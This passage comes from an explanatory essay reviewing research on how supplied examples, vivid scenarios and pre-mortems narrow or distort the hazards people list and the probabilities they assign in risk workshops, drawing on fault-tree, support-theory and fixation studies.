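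In the first experiment, with 44 students, the average score for fangs, spikes and weapons was 9% among those who had seen the hostile creatures and 1% among those who had seen none. For horns, claws and coverings, it was 12% against 3%. The hostile theme therefore carried over to unseen features about as strongly as the seen features did. Across all three experiments, only 4 of the 142 people who saw hostile creatures both mentioned hostility afterwards and could name a feature that the creatures shared.

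A hostile theme could affect students' drawings even without examples. In the second experiment, some students unscrambled 60 sentences, many of them hostile, then spent 12 minutes on an unrelated task before drawing. They saw no example creatures but scored 18% for horns, claws and coverings, compared with 5% for students who had unscrambled neutral sentences. In the third experiment, students who saw neutral creatures after the hostile sentences scored 4%, compared with 13% for those who saw hostile creatures. Psychologists have since had trouble repeating several well-known results that rely on similarly subtle cues, so the effect of the examples is the safer finding.

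In the toy model, suppose two of the seven unshown hazards share a theme with the three examples, and that the examples raise the strength of each from 1 to 2, bringing the total strength to 21. The chance that the next hazard is an unshown one rises from 37% to 43%, but the five hazards outside the theme have a combined chance of only 24%, compared with 50% if the facilitator had shown nothing.

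A hospital team that hears about a cyberattack might then list theft of patient records, sabotage by a former employee and a fraudulent supplier. None of these was in the story, so a facilitator who checked only for copying would find nothing wrong. But all three involve someone who means harm, and the team may still have missed a badly designed screen that leads honest staff into mistakes.

### Pleasing the organiser or saving effort

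Participants may reasonably assume that an example shows the kind of answer the organiser wants. Vasconcelos and colleagues raise this possibility about their own bicycle experiments, where they introduced the sketch as an example of how to present ideas. Students may have taken the sketch as a suggestion to design a bicycle.

A wish to comply can't fully explain why people conform to examples, because they can't deliberately follow a theme they haven't noticed. Very few students in the study by Marsh and colleagues showed any sign of noticing the hostile theme, though the questionnaire may have missed some vague awareness. Smith and colleagues also found that students conformed to the sample creatures even when asked to make theirs as different as possible. Compliance may matter more at work than in a laboratory, because the person who supplied the example may be the participant's manager.

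It is harder to rule out that people copy to save effort. Copying for this reason would presumably leave time for more ideas, yet the engineers who saw the peanut-sheller drawing produced fewer, despite a prize for the most solutions. The students who kept the invented words in view could have checked their answers with a glance, but they conformed as much as the others. Perhaps they didn't think to check or didn't want to make the effort. A better test would be to pay people for each idea that differs from the example and see whether they still copy.

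### Do warnings work?

Jansson and Smith found that design students repeated features they had been told to avoid. But Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005), in *Following the wrong footsteps*, found that a warning can work. They gave people without design training a problem such as designing a spill-proof coffee cup or a car-mounted bicycle rack. One group saw no example, another saw a flawed example with its flaws described, and a third saw the flawed example with instructions to avoid the problematic elements. The 89 participants in the first experiment thought aloud as they worked, while the 60 in the second did not.

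*The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving* (Chrysikou and Weisberg, 2003) reported that people who were only told about an example's flaws tended to follow the example anyway. Instructing people to avoid the flaws reduced this, and in the first experiment it eliminated fixation on the measures used. These were similarity to the example and repetition of its flaws, not the number of different kinds of solution, so the warning may have stopped people copying without leading them to explore more widely.

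Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a warning made little difference. Their 303 engineering students included the two Cambridge groups described earlier. Other students saw the same sketch of a modular bicycle with instructions ranging from "make sure you do not use features from this example" to "make sure you use features from this example". The table gives the results of the first study, which had about 27 students per group.

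| Condition | Ideas per student | Ideas that were bicycles | Ideas with a structural feature of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 2.39 | 60% | 12% |
| Example, "make sure you do not use" | 1.50 | 85% | 8% |
| Example, "avoid using" | 1.30 | 89% | 21% |
| Example, no instruction | 1.48 | 90% | 11% |
| Example, "consider using" | 1.41 | 95% | 44% |
| Example, "make sure you use" | 1.54 | 84% | 57% |

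Students who were allowed or told to copy the example did so. Students given no instruction repeated its features about as often as students who had never seen it, so a warning had very little copying to prevent. Students told not to copy repeated the features about as often as those given no instruction. Chrysikou and Weisberg's unwarned participants copied a good deal, so their warning had more copying to prevent.

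The example mainly reduced the number of alternatives to a bicycle that students proposed. It had little effect on the number of bicycle ideas, which averaged between 1.15 and 1.43 per student in every group. The 28 students who saw no example came up with 27 alternatives, about one each, while the 136 who saw it came up with 23, about one for every six students. An instruction not to use the features of a modular bicycle doesn't address this loss of alternatives, because it doesn't tell students to stop thinking about bicycles. The extra time spent drawing may also account for some of the gap in alternatives.

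A second study, with 135 new students and a telescopic bicycle, gave almost the same results for the number of ideas and the share that were bicycles. The strictest ban did no better in this study. Under that ban, 64% of ideas contained a feature of the example, compared with 62% for students who had to copy it and 36% for students who had seen no example. Vasconcelos and colleagues analysed the two discouraged groups together and found no reliable difference from the group with no instruction. Many of the telescopic bicycle's features were common, so students could easily have included them by chance.

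A warning may do more when it names whole ideas to avoid. In one experiment, 144 undergraduates at the University of Illinois at Chicago had three minutes to think of creative uses for a car tyre. Some saw a written list of five very common uses, such as a swing, a seat or a flower planter. Students who were told to avoid the uses on the list produced more original ideas than any other group. An idea counted as original if it made up no more than 1% of all responses. The list alone did not help, and neither did a general instruction to avoid ideas that others might have.

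Excluding the five listed uses, the warned students' ideas also fell into more categories, 3.9 on average against 3.2 for the others. This is partly because students who saw no list devoted almost two of their ideas to those five uses.

The results were less encouraging when the researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of the five uses and another 144 students. The photographs alone reduced originality, and adding the warning only brought it back to roughly the level of students who had seen no photographs. Students told to avoid common ideas also reported feeling more stuck. The researchers suggested that pictures make typical uses more vivid and harder to put aside. If so, a warning should work less well after a video of an accident than after a bullet point about it. The experiments tested only one object and a very short task, so this prediction remains a guess.

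The toy model suggests that warnings may also vary because some change only what people write down, not what they think of. Suppose people still think of the three shown hazards as often as before but leave them off their lists. The lists will contain no copies, but the chance that the next thought is an unshown hazard stays at 7/19, so people will find the other hazards no faster. If they can put the three out of mind, every thought will go to the other seven. Chrysikou and Weisberg's measures would show an improvement in either case, whereas the tyre researchers' count of original ideas would probably rise only if people searched elsewhere. The written list may have helped because it showed students exactly which ideas to stop pursuing.

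An obvious hazard may be the one most likely to hurt somebody, so it can't be dismissed the way a tyre swing can when people are asked for unusual uses. Telling people to avoid obvious hazards is safe only if those hazards are already on the list. People might also take the warning to cover hazards that merely resemble the obvious ones, and so leave out a second, different way for the system to go down.

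### Fixation without an example

People who see no example can fixate on their own first idea instead. The University of Michigan's *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas from others* (2020) describes an experiment in which about 120 students worked on the coffee cup or the bicycle rack. Half saw an example solution, and the other half began with their own design. Everyone then spent 30 minutes producing further ideas. Students without an example produced more ideas, but these resembled their own first design more closely than the other students' ideas resembled the supplied example. Both groups became less fixated in a second session, when the researchers prompted them to try different strategies.

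The comparison probably exaggerates the influence of a first idea. Two designs by the same person are likely to resemble each other because the person brings the same knowledge and habits to both, even if the first had no effect on the second. A stranger's design doesn't share that connection with the student's later work. The finding still shows that a person's ideas can stay close together without an outside example, whatever the cause.

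People also take examples from common knowledge. Marsh and colleagues describe work by Ward, who asked people to invent animals for another planet. Participants saw no samples, but they still drew creatures with symmetrical bodies, sense organs and limbs, even when he asked for something beyond their wildest imagination. In a related experiment, most of the creatures could move, but hardly any used propellers or jet propulsion.

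The fourth experiment with invented words shows how an example can strengthen or displace such habits. Participants made up names for pastas, painkillers and chemical elements. People who saw no examples used an ending typical of the category, such as *-i* or *-a* for pasta, 17% of the time. The rate was 33% among people who had seen real names, although the researchers had told them not to copy, and 11% among people who had seen names with unusual endings. The unusual examples therefore drew people away from their usual answers, though some adopted the unusual endings instead.

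A hospital team that hears no example will still have stories of its own, and its members may well have the same ones in mind. If everyone remembers last winter's outage, that memory can influence the team's list as a facilitator's example would. An organiser who takes the cyberattack off the opening slide still has no control over what the team remembers.

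## Do supplied scenarios distort judgements of what is likely and what is missing?

In many exercises, participants list hazards and then judge how likely each one is, which deserve attention first and sometimes how much the list leaves out. Psychologists have studied such judgements by describing the same possibilities in different ways and comparing the probabilities people give. The description greatly affects those probabilities, even when the people know the subject well.

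### A diagram with branches missing

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. Engineers use fault trees to estimate how often a system will fail, so it matters whether readers notice a missing branch. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* with a tree for a car that fails to start.

The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh category, "all other problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start and estimated how many belonged to each category. Two other groups did the same using trees with three branches removed. The researchers told everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities.

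Students with a shorter tree should have put more under "all other problems", because that category now also covered the missing branches. The table shows the average percentages, which the same researchers repeated in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

| Category | Full tree (93 students) | No starting, ignition or mischief branch (29 students) | No battery, fuel or engine branch (26 students) |
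|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | – |
| Starting system | 20 | – | 36 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | – |
| Ignition system | 14 | – | 34 |
| Engine | 8 | 12 | – |
| Mischief | 5 | – | 7 |
| **All other problems** | **8** | **14** | **23** |
| **What "other" should have been** | **8** | **47** | **61** |

Students whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches put 14% under "other" instead of 47%. If they had forgotten those branches completely and divided the 100 delays among the remaining categories in the same proportions as the students with the full tree, they would have put 13% under "other", so their actual answer was very close to total neglect. Students whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches did a little better. They put 23% under "other", where total neglect would have given 17%, perhaps because a flat battery is hard to forget.

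Fischhoff and colleagues also tested car mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. The 13 who saw the full tree put 6% under "other". The 16 whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches put 21.5% there, but they should have put 44% to be consistent with the full tree. Slovic and colleagues described the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh. If the mechanics had ignored the omissions completely, they would have put about 10% under "other", so they made roughly a third of the necessary adjustment, while students with the same tree made almost none. The groups of mechanics were small, so this difference could be due to chance, but in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also less biased by missing categories, though they still did not adjust fully.

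In a further study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower likelihood of a starting failure from any cause than people who saw the full tree. An incomplete list can therefore make the whole system look safer and make the listed problems look like a larger share of the total.

The "correct" figures of 47% and 61% come from other students' estimates, not from repair records. Students using the full tree attributed 26% of failures to the battery and mechanics attributed 41%, so they can't both have been right. The experiments show that people's answers depend heavily on the diagram, but they don't show that the full tree led to accurate answers.

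### Forgotten, or put under another heading?

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low estimates. The first is that people may not think of the missing causes, which is what we would expect if ideas compete in memory. The second is ambiguity, because someone who thinks of a faulty starter motor may count it as a battery problem if the tree has no branch for starters. The third is that people may trust the tree and assume that whoever drew it would have included anything important.

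To separate these, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was, asked people to generate causes, and separately examined how people sorted causes into categories. They concluded that poor recall broadly threatens estimates of likelihood and that ambiguity can add to the problem.

Leaving a hazard off a list is worse than putting it in the wrong category. If a hospital team counts faulty data from another department under "wrong ranking of patients", it may choose a remedy that doesn't deal with the source, but somebody has at least thought of the problem. If nobody has thought of it, the team will leave it out of both its estimates and its remedies.

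### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account of such results. People attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that the person can see for it. If exactly one of the descriptions *A* and *B* is true, the judged probability of *A* is

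P(*A*, *B*) = s(*A*) / (s(*A*) + s(*B*)),

where s stands for support.

A vague description usually has less support than a specific one that covers the same possibilities. Spelling out the contents of a category, called unpacking, can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make them pay more attention to ones they already had in mind.

Suppose the hazards on a hospital's list have a total support of 9 and an unspecified "other" has a support of 1. A participant will then give "other" a probability of 1/10, or 10%. If the facilitator replaces "other" with faulty data, the supplier's withdrawal and a legal dispute, each with a support of 1, the three together get 3/12, or 25%. Their probability rises even though the hospital is no more dangerous and all three were already part of "other".

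The 25% is an upper limit, because in support theory the support for a category is at most the sum of the support for its parts. A single line that names all three hazards can have any level of support between that of the vague version and that sum, so an organiser who gives each hazard its own line would tend to get a higher total than one who puts them all on one line.

The formula can also measure how much support causes lost in the car experiment when they were grouped under "other", if the shares on the full tree serve as the support for each branch. The battery, fuel and engine branches had a combined support of 53. "Other" received 14% beside them, so its support must have been about 9, because 9/(53 + 9) is roughly 14%. The causes grouped under "other" had a combined support of 47 on the full tree, so "other" kept about 19% of their support. The same calculation also gives about 19%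 for the tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, and about 35% for the mechanics.

Unpacking the alternatives to a vivid scenario should also make the scenario seem less likely, even if nobody disputes any of its details. Suppose a cyberattack has a support of 4 and "some other failure" also has 4, so the attack gets 50%. If the facilitator replaces "some other failure" with three named failures that have a support of 2 each, the attack drops to 4/10, or 40%.

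In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) showed that evidence can also raise the judged probability of every option at once. They told 115 Stanford students and staff one course that a fictional student had taken, and asked how likely it was that the student's main subject was economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Each fictional student had exactly one of these main subjects, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but only seven participants had totals of 100% or less. Totals were also higher for courses that suit all four subjects, such as statistics, than for courses that suit none of them, such as French literature.

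Koehler and colleagues suggest that people examine the other possibilities less carefully as the evidence for one gets stronger. Suppose that when people group the other possibilities as "not this one", the group keeps a fraction *w* of their combined support. If the four subjects have equal support, each gets a probability of 1/(1 + 3*w*). With *w* = 0.8, each gets 29% and the total is 118%. If stronger evidence for all four lowers *w* to 0.5, each gets 40% and the total is 160%.

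A grim briefing could have a similar effect on a workshop by making every listed hazard more credible. The facilitator might not notice this from the totals, because several hazards can occur in the same project, so their probabilities can properly add up to more than 100%. Expertise doesn't seem to remove the problem, since Koehler and colleagues also cite totals above 100% among physicians and options traders.

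Tversky and Koehler found that the excess was smaller when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. But asking for frequencies may not be an easy remedy, because the students in the car experiment judged frequencies, out of 100 delayed trips, and still neglected most of what was missing.

### Why a detailed story can seem likelier

Adding detail to a story can't make it more probable. Every flood caused by an earthquake is a flood, so "an earthquake that causes a flood" can't be likelier than "a flood". *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that people often break this rule, which is called the conjunction rule.

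Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students in 1982 to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. Half judged the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half that of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

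Professional forecasters made the same error. A 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul had 115 participants, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, giving an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension, giving 0.47%, more than three times as much.

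Different people judged the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The people who heard only about the flood may not have thought of an earthquake. If so, their estimate was too low, and mentioning the earthquake was a useful reminder. The comparison doesn't show which estimate was closer to the truth.

This defence doesn't work when one person sees both versions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether it was more probable that a randomly chosen man had had one or more heart attacks, or that he had had one or more and was over 55. The second statement can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. When the heart attacks and the age belonged to two unrelated men, the share fell to 29%. The link between age and heart attacks seems to have caused much of the error.

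Tversky and Kahneman's explanation involves anchoring. People naturally ask how likely an outcome would be if the suggested cause occurred, and the answer is often high. They don't necessarily confuse this with the question they were asked, but the high value still pulls their estimate up.

Some details should distort judgement more than others. Studying crimes and motives, Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tended to make an act seem more likely if it explained the act well, was fairly likely in itself and did not come to mind immediately. In the forecasting study, adding a sharp rise in oil prices to a 30% fall in American oil consumption raised the average probability estimate only from 0.22% to 0.36%. They suggested that the effect was smaller because people would have thought of a price rise anyway. A facilitator who opens a workshop with a plausible but surprising story is choosing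 the kind of detail most likely to inflate estimates.

Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They objected to using scenarios as the main way to assess probability, partly because scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps. A careful plan can instead fail in many ways that are each unlikely. Suppose a scenario has four steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the one before. The probability of the whole chain is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If a plan has 20 independent weak points, each with a 2% chance of failing, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The scenario may well feel more threatening, because every step in it is likely and no single weak point is likely to fail.

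### Hazards that are easy to picture

People often judge an event as likely if they can easily recall or imagine examples of it. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common events tend to be easier to recall, but a recent disaster or a frightening film can make a rare event just as easy to picture.

Slovic and colleagues inferred that discussing an improbable hazard may make it seem riskier, regardless of the evidence. They gave the example of scientists who raised the remote risks of recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The scientists were praised at first, but the public debate became heated and they soon regretted raising the subject. The episode fits the explanation, but it is one case, and the critics may have had other reasons for concern.

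In a more systematic study, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged how often 41 causes of death occur. They generally knew which causes were very common and which were very rare, but they overestimated the dramatic ones. They judged homicide to be about as frequent as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people.

Coverage in two American newspapers had a similar slant. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the papers carried about three times as many articles on homicide. People's estimates of how often each cause of death occurred correlated at about .70 with the number of deaths the papers reported. Slovic and colleagues pointed out that readers' opinions may also influence what newspapers print, so the correlation doesn't prove that the coverage misled anyone.

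Familiar events can also limit how bad a future people imagine. Slovic and colleagues cite Robert Kates's work on flood plain residents, who seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they should worry about. By analogy, a hospital team that hears about a three-week outage may plan for three weeks without considering a longer one.

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether supplied scenarios have distorted their judgement. In one experiment, 30% of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide, when in fact suicide was more common. An organiser therefore learns little by asking participants how sure they are of their scores.

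### Ranking risks after a vivid scenario

The ranking of the listed hazards may be more reliable than the probabilities attached to them. In the car experiment, students with a shortened tree greatly overestimated every remaining branch, but they ranked the branches in the same order as students with the full tree. The mechanics also ranked battery, fuel and engine in the same order. If an exercise treats every hazard alike, its organiser can trust the ranking more than a claim that a particular hazard accounts for 40% of the danger.

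An opening scenario usually gives one hazard a cause, characters and consequences, and the others a line each. The conjunction results suggest that participants will then judge the detailed hazard too likely compared with the others.

The story can also change the ranking by changing the list. In the invented hospital case, the group that heard about the cyberattack listed five kinds of outage. Suppose that outages, wrong rankings, excessive trust in the software and faulty data each have a support of 2, so that each gets 25%. If the group scores its five kinds of outage separately, with a support of 1 each, outages together get 5/11, or 45%. Outages move to the top because the story led the group to describe them in more detail. Sorting the entries into categories before scoring them would avoid some of this, but members who had just spent ten minutes on outages might still find them easier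 to picture.

A ranking also gives no information about hazards that nobody listed, even when experts rate a fixed list of AI risks. An organiser could ask the group to score "everything else" as a final entry, but the car experiment suggests that the score would be much too low. Suppose the missing hazards deserve 40% of the total. If "everything else" keeps only 19% of their support, as it did for the students, the group will give it about 11%. At the mechanics' rate of 35%, the group would give it about 19%, so even an experienced team could easily conclude that its list was nearly complete.

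## Do pre-mortems and scenario workshops turn up new failures or familiar ones?

People who recommend pre-mortems often claim that imagining a failure has already happened makes a team 30% better at finding reasons for it. Such an improvement might offset some of the narrowing that examples cause. The figure comes from an experiment, but the experimenters counted reasons without checking whether they were correct or new. Researchers testing pre-mortems since then have often measured people's confidence in a plan instead of the failures they listed.

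### Where the 30% comes from

In his 2007 article, Klein wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", citing 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. In *The premortem*, Collins compared this claim with the research. Mitchell and colleagues asked some people to imagine that an event had certainly happened and others to consider that it might happen. Those who treated the event as certain came up with about 30% more reasons for it, but the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were.

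The word "correctly" therefore adds a claim that the experiment can't support. Nobody can mark a reason for a future failure as correct until the project is over, and the extra reasons may be variations on earlier ones. In the toy model of memory, the number of reasons grows faster than the number of categories they cover. Suppose a person's reasons fall at random into ten equally likely categories. Ten reasons will cover 6.5 categories on average, and thirteen will cover 7.5. So 30% more reasons cover only about 15% more categories, and the gain is smaller if the person uses the extra reasons to elaborate on a favourite category.

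The claim has also changed as people have repeated it. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 paper from EFCOG, an association of contractors to the US Department of Energy, cites research as supporting a rise of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks. That wording turns an approximate average into a maximum and reasons into risks. A reader of either version could easily conclude that a pre-mortem uncovers nearly a third more of the dangers a project faces, which nobody had measured.

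### Confidence falls, but does the list improve?

Collins calls the academic literature on pre-mortems thin. In the best-known experiment, by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), 178 university students in five conditions assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Students who did a pre-mortem, imagining that the plan had already failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed pros and cons or only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group, perhaps partly because it had fallen furthest.

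Students who listed only cons were also looking for faults, so the difference between them and the pre-mortem group probably came from the assumption that the plan had failed. Veinott and colleagues similarly credited the certainty of failure, as well as the focus on reasons for it. Many planners are overconfident, and a drop in confidence may persuade a manager to look at a plan again.

Confidence can fall even if nobody has thought of anything new, as support theory would predict. Suppose a plan's success has a support of 8 and its failure has a support of 2, so people are 80% confident. The pre-mortem then leads them to split failure into four separate reasons, each with a support of 1. Their confidence drops to 8/(8 + 4), or 67%, although the whole team may already have known all four reasons.

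In their conference poster *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott reported the same effect on confidence with a different plan. They told 53 students to imagine an email from their university about a possible security breach, giving everyone five days to change their password or lose network access. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, others that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only the pre-mortem group's confidence changed by a significantly different amount from the control group's.

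Keysor and colleagues also state in their poster that a small change in procedure "led to better idea generation", but they reported only ratings of confidence and understanding and left the reasons and solutions to future studies. The results may be consistent with better ideas but are not evidence of them.

### Checking the risks against a real project

Gallop, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, came closer to testing whether pre-mortems find failures that planners overlook, by comparing them with brainstorming. A black swan here is an unprecedented, potentially catastrophic risk that is hard to predict. Collins, describing the experiment from the 2016 journal article, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six.

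Each team learned one of the two techniques and then had 45 minutes to identify risks in a plan and recommend changes. The plan, based on a real project, was to fit a proximity fuse, which detonates near a target, to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique had produced it. Risks that scored above 70 on both counted as "quality" risks. The panel also checked which of the teams' risks had occurred in the real project after its planners missed them.

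Pre-mortem teams identified significantly more quality risks than brainstorming teams, recommended more effective changes to the plan and were better at finding black swans. This is the strongest evidence that a pre-mortem can turn up failures that the planners overlooked, because the panel could compare the answers with a real outcome. In Gallop's summary, the pre-mortem had the advantage in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that it had no such advantage in others.

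It is unclear how far the experiment's result applies elsewhere. Participants worked in teams of four to six, so there were only 17 to 25 teams, and all of them worked on the same torpedo. A failure that surprised the original planners might be familiar to engineers who trained later, and a participant who knew the history could have remembered it. If the teams followed Klein's steps, pre-mortem participants also wrote down their ideas before anyone spoke, whereas people normally brainstorm aloud. Some of the gain could therefore come from the silent writing rather than from assuming failure.

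Creativity scores also don't measure variety, since all of a team's quality risks could concern the fuse's sensitivity.

### Whom do people blame?

*Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, examines the kinds of reasons people give. It reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 online participants in total. Participants predicted basketball playoff results, made fantasy football predictions, set health goals or tried to solve anagrams. Some imagined a bad outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good outcome, imagined an outcome that the researchers had not described as good or bad, or did no such exercise.

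The pre-mortem reduced confidence, as it did for Veinott and colleagues. It also led people to attribute the outcome to things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, more often than explaining an imagined success did. Gandhi and colleagues call this a self-serving bias. They found no difference in whether people acted to improve their results.

The reasons people gave for failure were not necessarily wrong. Nobody watching at home can control a basketball game, and someone who credits an imagined win to their own skill may be the more biased of the two. But a hazard list that favors outside causes can be incomplete even if every entry is true. The hospital team from earlier might blame its software's failure on a cyberattack, an unreliable supplier and poor data from other departments, and leave out its own decision to train only the day staff. Whether real teams do this is uncertain,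 since Gandhi's participants were thinking about personal goals and predictions, and members of a hospital team may be willing to blame one another.

The causes people name may also depend on when they place the event. In *Temporal Perspective and Attributions*, participants imagined themselves or someone else succeeding or failing in the past, present or future, and in a second study students explained their own exam results. The researchers argue that the stability of the causes people name changes over time, meaning whether they are lasting, like a lack of ability, or temporary, like a bad night's sleep. A pre-mortem asks people to treat a future failure as past, so it may change the mix of causes as well as the number.

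A pre-mortem and a request for a worst-case scenario also seem to produce different mixes of reasons, even when the number of reasons is about the same, which suggests that the opening question influences which reasons people think of. A different mix isn't necessarily a wider one, so a team that wants wide coverage would need to know which categories each question leaves out.

### What workplace pre-mortems have found

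Since 2007, project teams at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina, have used pre-mortems to identify risks. EFCOG examined 39 of these sessions, in which teams identified 1,232 risks. The average was 32 per session, with a range of 11 to 60. A session took about three hours, including time to decide how to handle each risk.

The project teams later went through each part of the work, such as design, permits or construction, to look for risks that the pre-mortem had missed. Of the 425 risks in the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems and 112 from the later reviews. EFCOG concluded that pre-mortems identify "the vast majority" of risks.

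The 74% overstates the pre-mortem's advantage over the reviews. The pre-mortem came first, so it got credit for every obvious risk, including those a review would also have found. Perttula and Liikkanen described a similar problem with examples, which can use up the common ideas before participants begin. If the teams had done the reviews first, the percentages might have been very different. The 425 risks also include only those somebody eventually listed, so the figures don't measure how many risks both methods missed.

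EFCOG found roughly the same proportions of major, moderate and low risks among the 112 later risks as among those from the pre-mortems. About 19% of the pre-mortem risks were either high or due to outside events beyond anyone's control. If the same share applies to the later risks, the pre-mortems missed about 21 major ones. EFCOG suggested that the later teams may have known more about their projects, or that the guide lists and risk topics they used helped them focus. If the lists and topics helped, prompts extended the list of risks instead of narrowing it, but the records don't show which explanation is right.

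EFCOG also claimed that pre-mortems are fast, with one risk identified and written down every 3.5 minutes. Many of these risks may not have reached a risk register. Project pre-mortems produced 34 risks each on average, and EFCOG graded the risks from 19 projects. If the 425 risks in the registers came from those 19 projects, their pre-mortems would have produced about 650 risks, of which only 313 reached a register. The teams may have merged duplicates or dropped weak entries.

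*Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, 2022) describes a smaller case, with more detail about what people thought of. The researchers' own six-person team was planning a device that libraries would lend out to connect people with little computer experience to a human tutor by video. The team held two pre-mortems in about an hour and a half, one on using the device and one on borrowing and returning it. Each included two minutes of silent writing.

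The sessions produced 30 failures and 33 solutions. The team judged that 15 of the solutions were new to every member, but it did not report how many of the failures were. Many of the failures look familiar, such as a dead battery, a dropped connection or a lost charger. Others seem less obvious, such as a librarian making the device sound hard to use or a borrower damaging it without anyone noticing. Some of the new solutions respond to ordinary failures. For example, the team realised that anxious beginners might blame themselves for an outage, so the device should tell them it is not their fault.

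Bettin and colleagues also judged novelty against their own earlier thinking, which is a reasonable standard for a design team but a low one for a session meant to find unforeseen dangers. An idea can be new to a team but well known to everyone who has run a library. The same low standard applies to testimony in an article published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. One of the article's authors, who led a team that reviewed military concepts and strategies from 2002 to 2007, recalled that in a couple of dozen reviews, the team and the sponsors always learned something new from a pre-mortem. The article doesn't say whether they would have learned as much from another kind of discussion of the same length.

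### Scenarios and the typical future

Participants in a scenario workshop develop a few coherent stories about the future, and people tend to fill such stories with typical events. Kane, Van Boven and McGraw (2012), in *Prototypical prospection*, asked 56 undergraduates to describe meetings with three different homeless people. Half the students set the meetings in the past year and half in the coming year. They then rated how similar the three people were and how closely they matched the average homeless person. In a second experiment, 73 people recruited online described either three times they had ordered pizza or three times they would order it in the future. In the table, higher numbers mean more similar or more typical.

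| What participants rated | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|
| Homeless people: similar to one another | 3.64 | 4.38 |
| Homeless people: like the average one | 3.97 | 4.65 |
| Pizza orders: similar to one another | 5.43 | 6.58 |
| Pizza orders: like a typical one | 6.71 | 7.38 |

In both experiments, the imagined future events were more alike and more typical. Participants rated their own descriptions, which is a weakness. In another experiment, however, people who did not know whether a drawing showed a past or a future holiday judged the drawings of future holidays to be more typical.

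Kane and colleagues explain that real events limit what people remember, while people base imagined events on a general idea of what such events are like. Someone imagining a beach holiday thinks of sun, sand and surf, but an actual holiday may include getting locked on the balcony of an 18th-floor hotel room. People run risk workshops to find failures of this sort, and someone who imagines a typical holiday is unlikely to think of them.

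*Backward planning*, a journal article about how people predict when they will finish a task, makes a similar point about plans. People often base the prediction on a scenario in which each step leads to the next until the project succeeds. These scenarios tend to be idealised and oversimplified, with a few central features and little peripheral detail. Many failures start with a peripheral detail, such as a part that nobody ordered.

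If both findings apply to workshops, a group that writes three scenarios may end up with three versions of the same future. Supplying several different narratives, as the Danish organisers did, or choosing contrasting futures, as RIVM describes, should make the scenarios more varied. A group with two days and a checklist may well do better than a student describing a pizza order.

The experiments by Kane and colleagues did not involve workshops, groups or any search for risks. They also compared imagined events with remembered ones, whereas a pre-mortem asks people to look back on something that has not happened, so no real event supplies the odd details. People may therefore give more reasons in a pre-mortem than in an ordinary risk review but still draw on their idea of a typical failure, naming causes such as a late start, a tight budget or poor communication. Klein's example of the slow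 algorithm was more specific because it came from someone who knew the laptops.

### When people hear one another's ideas

Group members can narrow one another's thinking even if the organiser shows them no examples. *Collaborative fixation* (Kohn and Smith, 2010) reports three experiments on whether people fixate on ideas they receive from others. According to a summary on the blog Subrealism (2011), undergraduates suggested ways to improve Texas A&M University, either in small computer chat groups or alone. The researchers pooled the lists of those who worked alone to form "nominal groups", which produced more ideas than the chat groups, and more diverse ones.

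Kohn and Smith then varied how many of other people's ideas appeared in the chat window. Participants who saw many came up with less creative and less diverse ideas than those who saw few. *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, a dissertation that seems to report the same line of work, adds that people in a controlled setting conformed to ideas others had suggested. A colleague's suggestion can therefore act as a seed, as a facilitator's example can, except that nobody has chosen it in advance.

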